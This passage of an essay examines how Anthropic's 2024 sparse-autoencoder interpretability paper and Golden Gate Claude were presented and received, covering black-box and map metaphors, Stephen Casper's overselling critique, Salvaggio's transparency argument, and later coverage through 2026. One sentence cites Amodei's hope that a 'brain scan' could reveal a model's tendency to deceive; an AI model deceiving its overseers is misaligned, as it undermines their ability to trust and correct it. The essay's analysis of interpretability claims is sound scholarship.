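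But features that are close on this map have similar directions and are not necessarily connected. The bridge feature may have no influence on the feature for *Vertigo*. Features with little in common can also work together, as those for Kobe Bryant and capital cities did when the model produced the answer "Sacramento". The paper traces a few connections like these for particular prompts, but Anthropic acknowledged that knowing a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them". The paper therefore offers an incomplete list of features, with good evidence about some of them and very few of the connections between them.

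Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) uses the same comparison differently. It likens researchers' access to every parameter and activation in a model to having a perfect map of someone's brain, but says "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". On this view, the map was complete before anyone trained an SAE, and the difficulty is reading it.

### The black box

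A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing how it turns one into the other. Journalists were describing language models this way before the paper. In March 2024, for example, MIT Technology Review published *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*. Anthropic's announcement seemed to continue a story that many readers already knew.

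Anthropic could always see the numbers inside Claude, but it wrote in its post that opening the black box "doesn't necessarily help" because the long list of numbers inside has no clear meaning. Understanding the model in a useful sense would require an account of how it computes its answers. For the question about how to spend $10, that account would explain which features the words activate, how those features affect others in later layers, and why the model recommends one purchase over another. It should also let researchers predict how the answer would change if the amount were $10,000.

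The paper provides a partly readable description of the model's state at one point in that process, and a way to change that state. Someone who turns a screw inside a radio and hears the station change learns that the screw affects the tuning, but not how the radio works. Golden Gate Claude gave visitors the same kind of limited but real knowledge about the model, which is consistent with Anthropic's phrase "beginning to understand".

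In August 2024, Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* reported that scientists were working out what happens inside AI models. It quoted Marissa Connor, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who said it was important to understand why a model gives a specific output when people rely on it for something like medical diagnosis. A list of features from a single layer doesn't explain a diagnosis, because it might show that the model represented a symptom, but not how the model used that symptom or how much it affected the diagnosis.

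### The charge of overselling

The researcher Stephen Casper published a detailed criticism, *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), on the day the paper came out. On 5 May he had listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might achieve and given a probability for each. He judged that the paper had achieved the first three, which included having people look at what activates the features and giving a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task. In his view it had not achieved the other seven, one of which was to find and remove a harmful behaviour in a way that was competitive with other methods.

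Casper also gave the paper a score. For each item it achieved, it gained 1 − *p* points, where *p* was the probability he had assigned, and for each item it missed, it lost *p*. The total equals the number of items achieved minus the sum of the ten probabilities, which is the number he expected. The paper scored −0.74 with three items achieved, so he had expected 3.74:

$$3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

By this measure, the paper fell short by less than one item. Every item Casper had thought more likely than not happened, and none of the others did. The score also depends on which items he chose and how he marked them. His argument about which items were missing is stronger.

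Casper objected that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples and had not shown that its methods could compete with others on practical tasks. He called the examples "streetlight demos", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. When a commenter brought up the steering results, he replied that a better test would be to choose a set of changes to the model in advance, use an SAE to make them, and compare the result with other techniques. Anthropic instead made Golden Gate Claude by starting from a feature it had already found.

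The benchmarks of 2025 showed that Casper was right to ask for baselines, since prompting steered models far better than SAE features did. The prediction site Manifold also had a market on whether at least eight of his ten accomplishments for SAEs would be publicly achieved within a year. It resolved to "no" in June 2025.

Casper also criticised the paper's wording, including one of its key results, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." This is true if it means that some features of one large model are interpretable, but readers could easily take it to mean that most features of large models in general are. He called such statements motte-and-bailey claims, where someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when questioned. He added that the paper didn't cite the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues on misleading top examples, and that peer review,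 in which Anthropic did not take part, normally catches such problems. He was beginning to suspect that the research was better explained as "safety washing", the use of safety as publicity, than as practical safety work.

As evidence of real-world harm, Casper cited a policy memo that seemed to treat the black box problem as solved. A commenter quoted its claim that recent advances "have resolved this issue" and attributed it to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The memo predated the paper, so Casper's complaint concerned how Anthropic had presented its earlier interpretability work. Commenters replied that the firm was to blame for the error, and one doubted that Anthropic's publicity had misled it at all. Casper called the points "basically fair" but still expected broad claims to encourage the misconception.

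The memo shows what one firm told policymakers, but not where the firm got the idea. Comparing texts is similarly limited, because it can't show what readers came to believe. Researchers could test that by giving the headline, the article, the post and the paper's opening to different groups, then asking each group how much of the model they think Anthropic understood. Karny and colleagues tested a chart beside a chatbot conversation, which is very different from a news report.

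Salvaggio (2025) makes a broader criticism in *The Black Box Myth*, published on the website Tech Policy Press. He argues that AI companies benefit from the black box story because mystery makes their products seem more impressive and draws attention away from harm to real people. He distinguishes interpretability from transparency, by which he means publishing information such as the training data and the system prompt. A company can disclose these whenever it chooses, without new science.

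Salvaggio's distinction applies to the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, though he does not discuss it. Templeton and colleagues made millions of features public but, citing safety and competitive reasons, did not report the model's size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer.

Salvaggio's argument is weaker when he plays down the scientific problem. He writes that we know language models work by associating words in a vast vector space. That is true of every language model, so it can't explain why one of them gives a particular answer. He does accept that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is right about how little researchers know of the connections inside a network.

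### The defence

The researchers stated their doubts from the beginning. A commenter on Casper's post pointed to a section of the paper called "Inability to Evaluate", where the researchers raise the central objection themselves, questioning whether they are "really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". The same commenter quoted Olah's remark to the Times that there were lots of other challenges ahead, but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The remark is optimistic, but it doesn't suggest that the problem was solved.

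Another commenter argued that it was important to learn whether the method would work on a large model, since it might have failed. Outsiders could run many of the tests Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. The commenter also thought that eye-catching results help build interest in interpretability research. Casper called the experiments brilliant and credited the Times with "helpful critical commentary on limitations", although he suspected that Anthropic had arranged for the article to appear alongside the paper.

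The bridge is also arguably a good teaching example. General readers can do little with the fact that an SAE explains 65% of the variance, but they can see that a recipe with bridge bricks in it is strange, and understand that someone caused this by changing one thing inside the model. But the bridge feature was among the clearest that Anthropic had, and someone who knows only this example can't tell that many other features are much harder to interpret.

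Judged on wording alone, the titles and summary sentences are more open to the charge of overselling than the texts below them. The charge is weakest against the paper, which is long and full of qualifications, and against Roose's article. It is stronger against the title "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model" and the claim that millions of features are likely to be faithful parts of the model. Anthropic chose that wording itself, so journalists aren't responsible for it.

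### The black box in 2025 and 2026

Ten months after Golden Gate Claude, Fortune covered Anthropic's work on circuits in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025). This work traced how features influence one another as the model produces an answer, which addressed the gap that Anthropic had acknowledged in 2024. For example, researchers found that when the model writes a poem, it picks rhyming words in advance and then writes lines that end with them.

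Kahn reported, citing Anthropic, that the method only approximates what happens inside the model, that it misses shifts of attention between different parts of the text, and that an expert needs several hours to work out the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The only researcher he quoted was Josh Batson of Anthropic, who predicted that in "another year or two" people would know more about how models think than about how humans do. In its own post that day, Anthropic was more modest about how much its developers understood.

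Dario Amodei compared the same research to medical imaging, telling TIME in 2024 that Anthropic was "starting to make progress" on something like an X-ray or an MRI for AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he described a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He called Golden Gate Claude the most memorable use of the method so far.

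Comparing the research to a medical scan sets a higher standard than comparing it to a map, because a doctor may use a clear scan to rule out a disease, but an incomplete dictionary can't show that a model lacks a concept. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure matches the size of the largest dictionary, but about two thirds of that dictionary's features were dead. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and he openly acknowledged the "gap from abstract theory to practical value".

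Amodei felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He would bet on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most model problems by 2027. ABS-CBN's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* reported him as optimistic that the key to "fully deciphering AI" would be found within two years. The article went further than Amodei had, because detecting most problems is a much smaller achievement than deciphering the whole system.

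In February 2026 the New Yorker published "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either" by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had spent months visiting Anthropic. Nearly two years after Levy's headline in Wired, the article still used both of the metaphors from 2024, saying that language models "are black boxes" and that "new cartographers have begun to map this terrain". Longreads' recommendation of the article, *What Is Claude?* (2026), also described interpretability as a nascent field.

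Lewis-Kraus also describes the company as a black box. Its headquarters have no sign outside, visitors can't enter most of its floors, and access to the models is more restricted still. Salvaggio makes a similar point, that outsiders know little partly because of corporate decisions. One reader commented below the extract that the magazine should be careful with phrases like putting a model on the therapy couch, because "they are computers not people".

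Repeated announcements of this kind may have made some readers harder to impress. *J-Space: Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?*, a July 2026 community article on the Hugging Face website, opens with the news that Anthropic has managed to monitor Claude's internal thoughts and then asks, "Again?" The article notes that there had been many claims about reading a model's mind in the previous few years, and that the latest headlines were about consciousness.

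### Two openings of the same paper

The 2024 web version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* has no abstract, but Templeton and colleagues added one when they put the paper on arXiv in 2026. Most of the abstract presents the results confidently, starting with "We demonstrate". It ends by stating that "significant limitations remain", that the set of features is incomplete, and that the researchers lack "rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

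Anthropic's 2024 post described the features as "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. This doesn't strictly contradict the warning that there was no rigorous way to check, since something can be likely even if nobody can test it rigorously. But general readers in 2024 got the favourable judgement without the warning.

The new version's abstract puts both limitations before the introduction. The 2024 version already included them, much further down a long page, and scientific papers normally have an abstract, so the change doesn't prove that the researchers had changed their minds. The paragraphs that follow are unchanged, and the researchers are still "pleased to report extracting high-quality features".
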